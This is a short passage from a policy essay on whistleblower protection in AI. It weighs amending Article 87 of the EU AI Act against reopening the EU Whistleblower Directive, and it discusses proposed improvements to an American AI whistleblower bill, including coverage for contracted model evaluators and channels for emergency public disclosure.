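Campaigners fear that lawmakers would weaken the Directive if they reopened it, so it may be safer to start with the AI Act, which the EU already amended in 2026. Amending Article 87 would still not protect the engineer in San Francisco. An American bill could help her, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose improvements to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They warn that the bill could leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. They also make suggestions about reporting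 channels. Adding protection for public disclosure in an emergency would bring the bill closer to the Directive.
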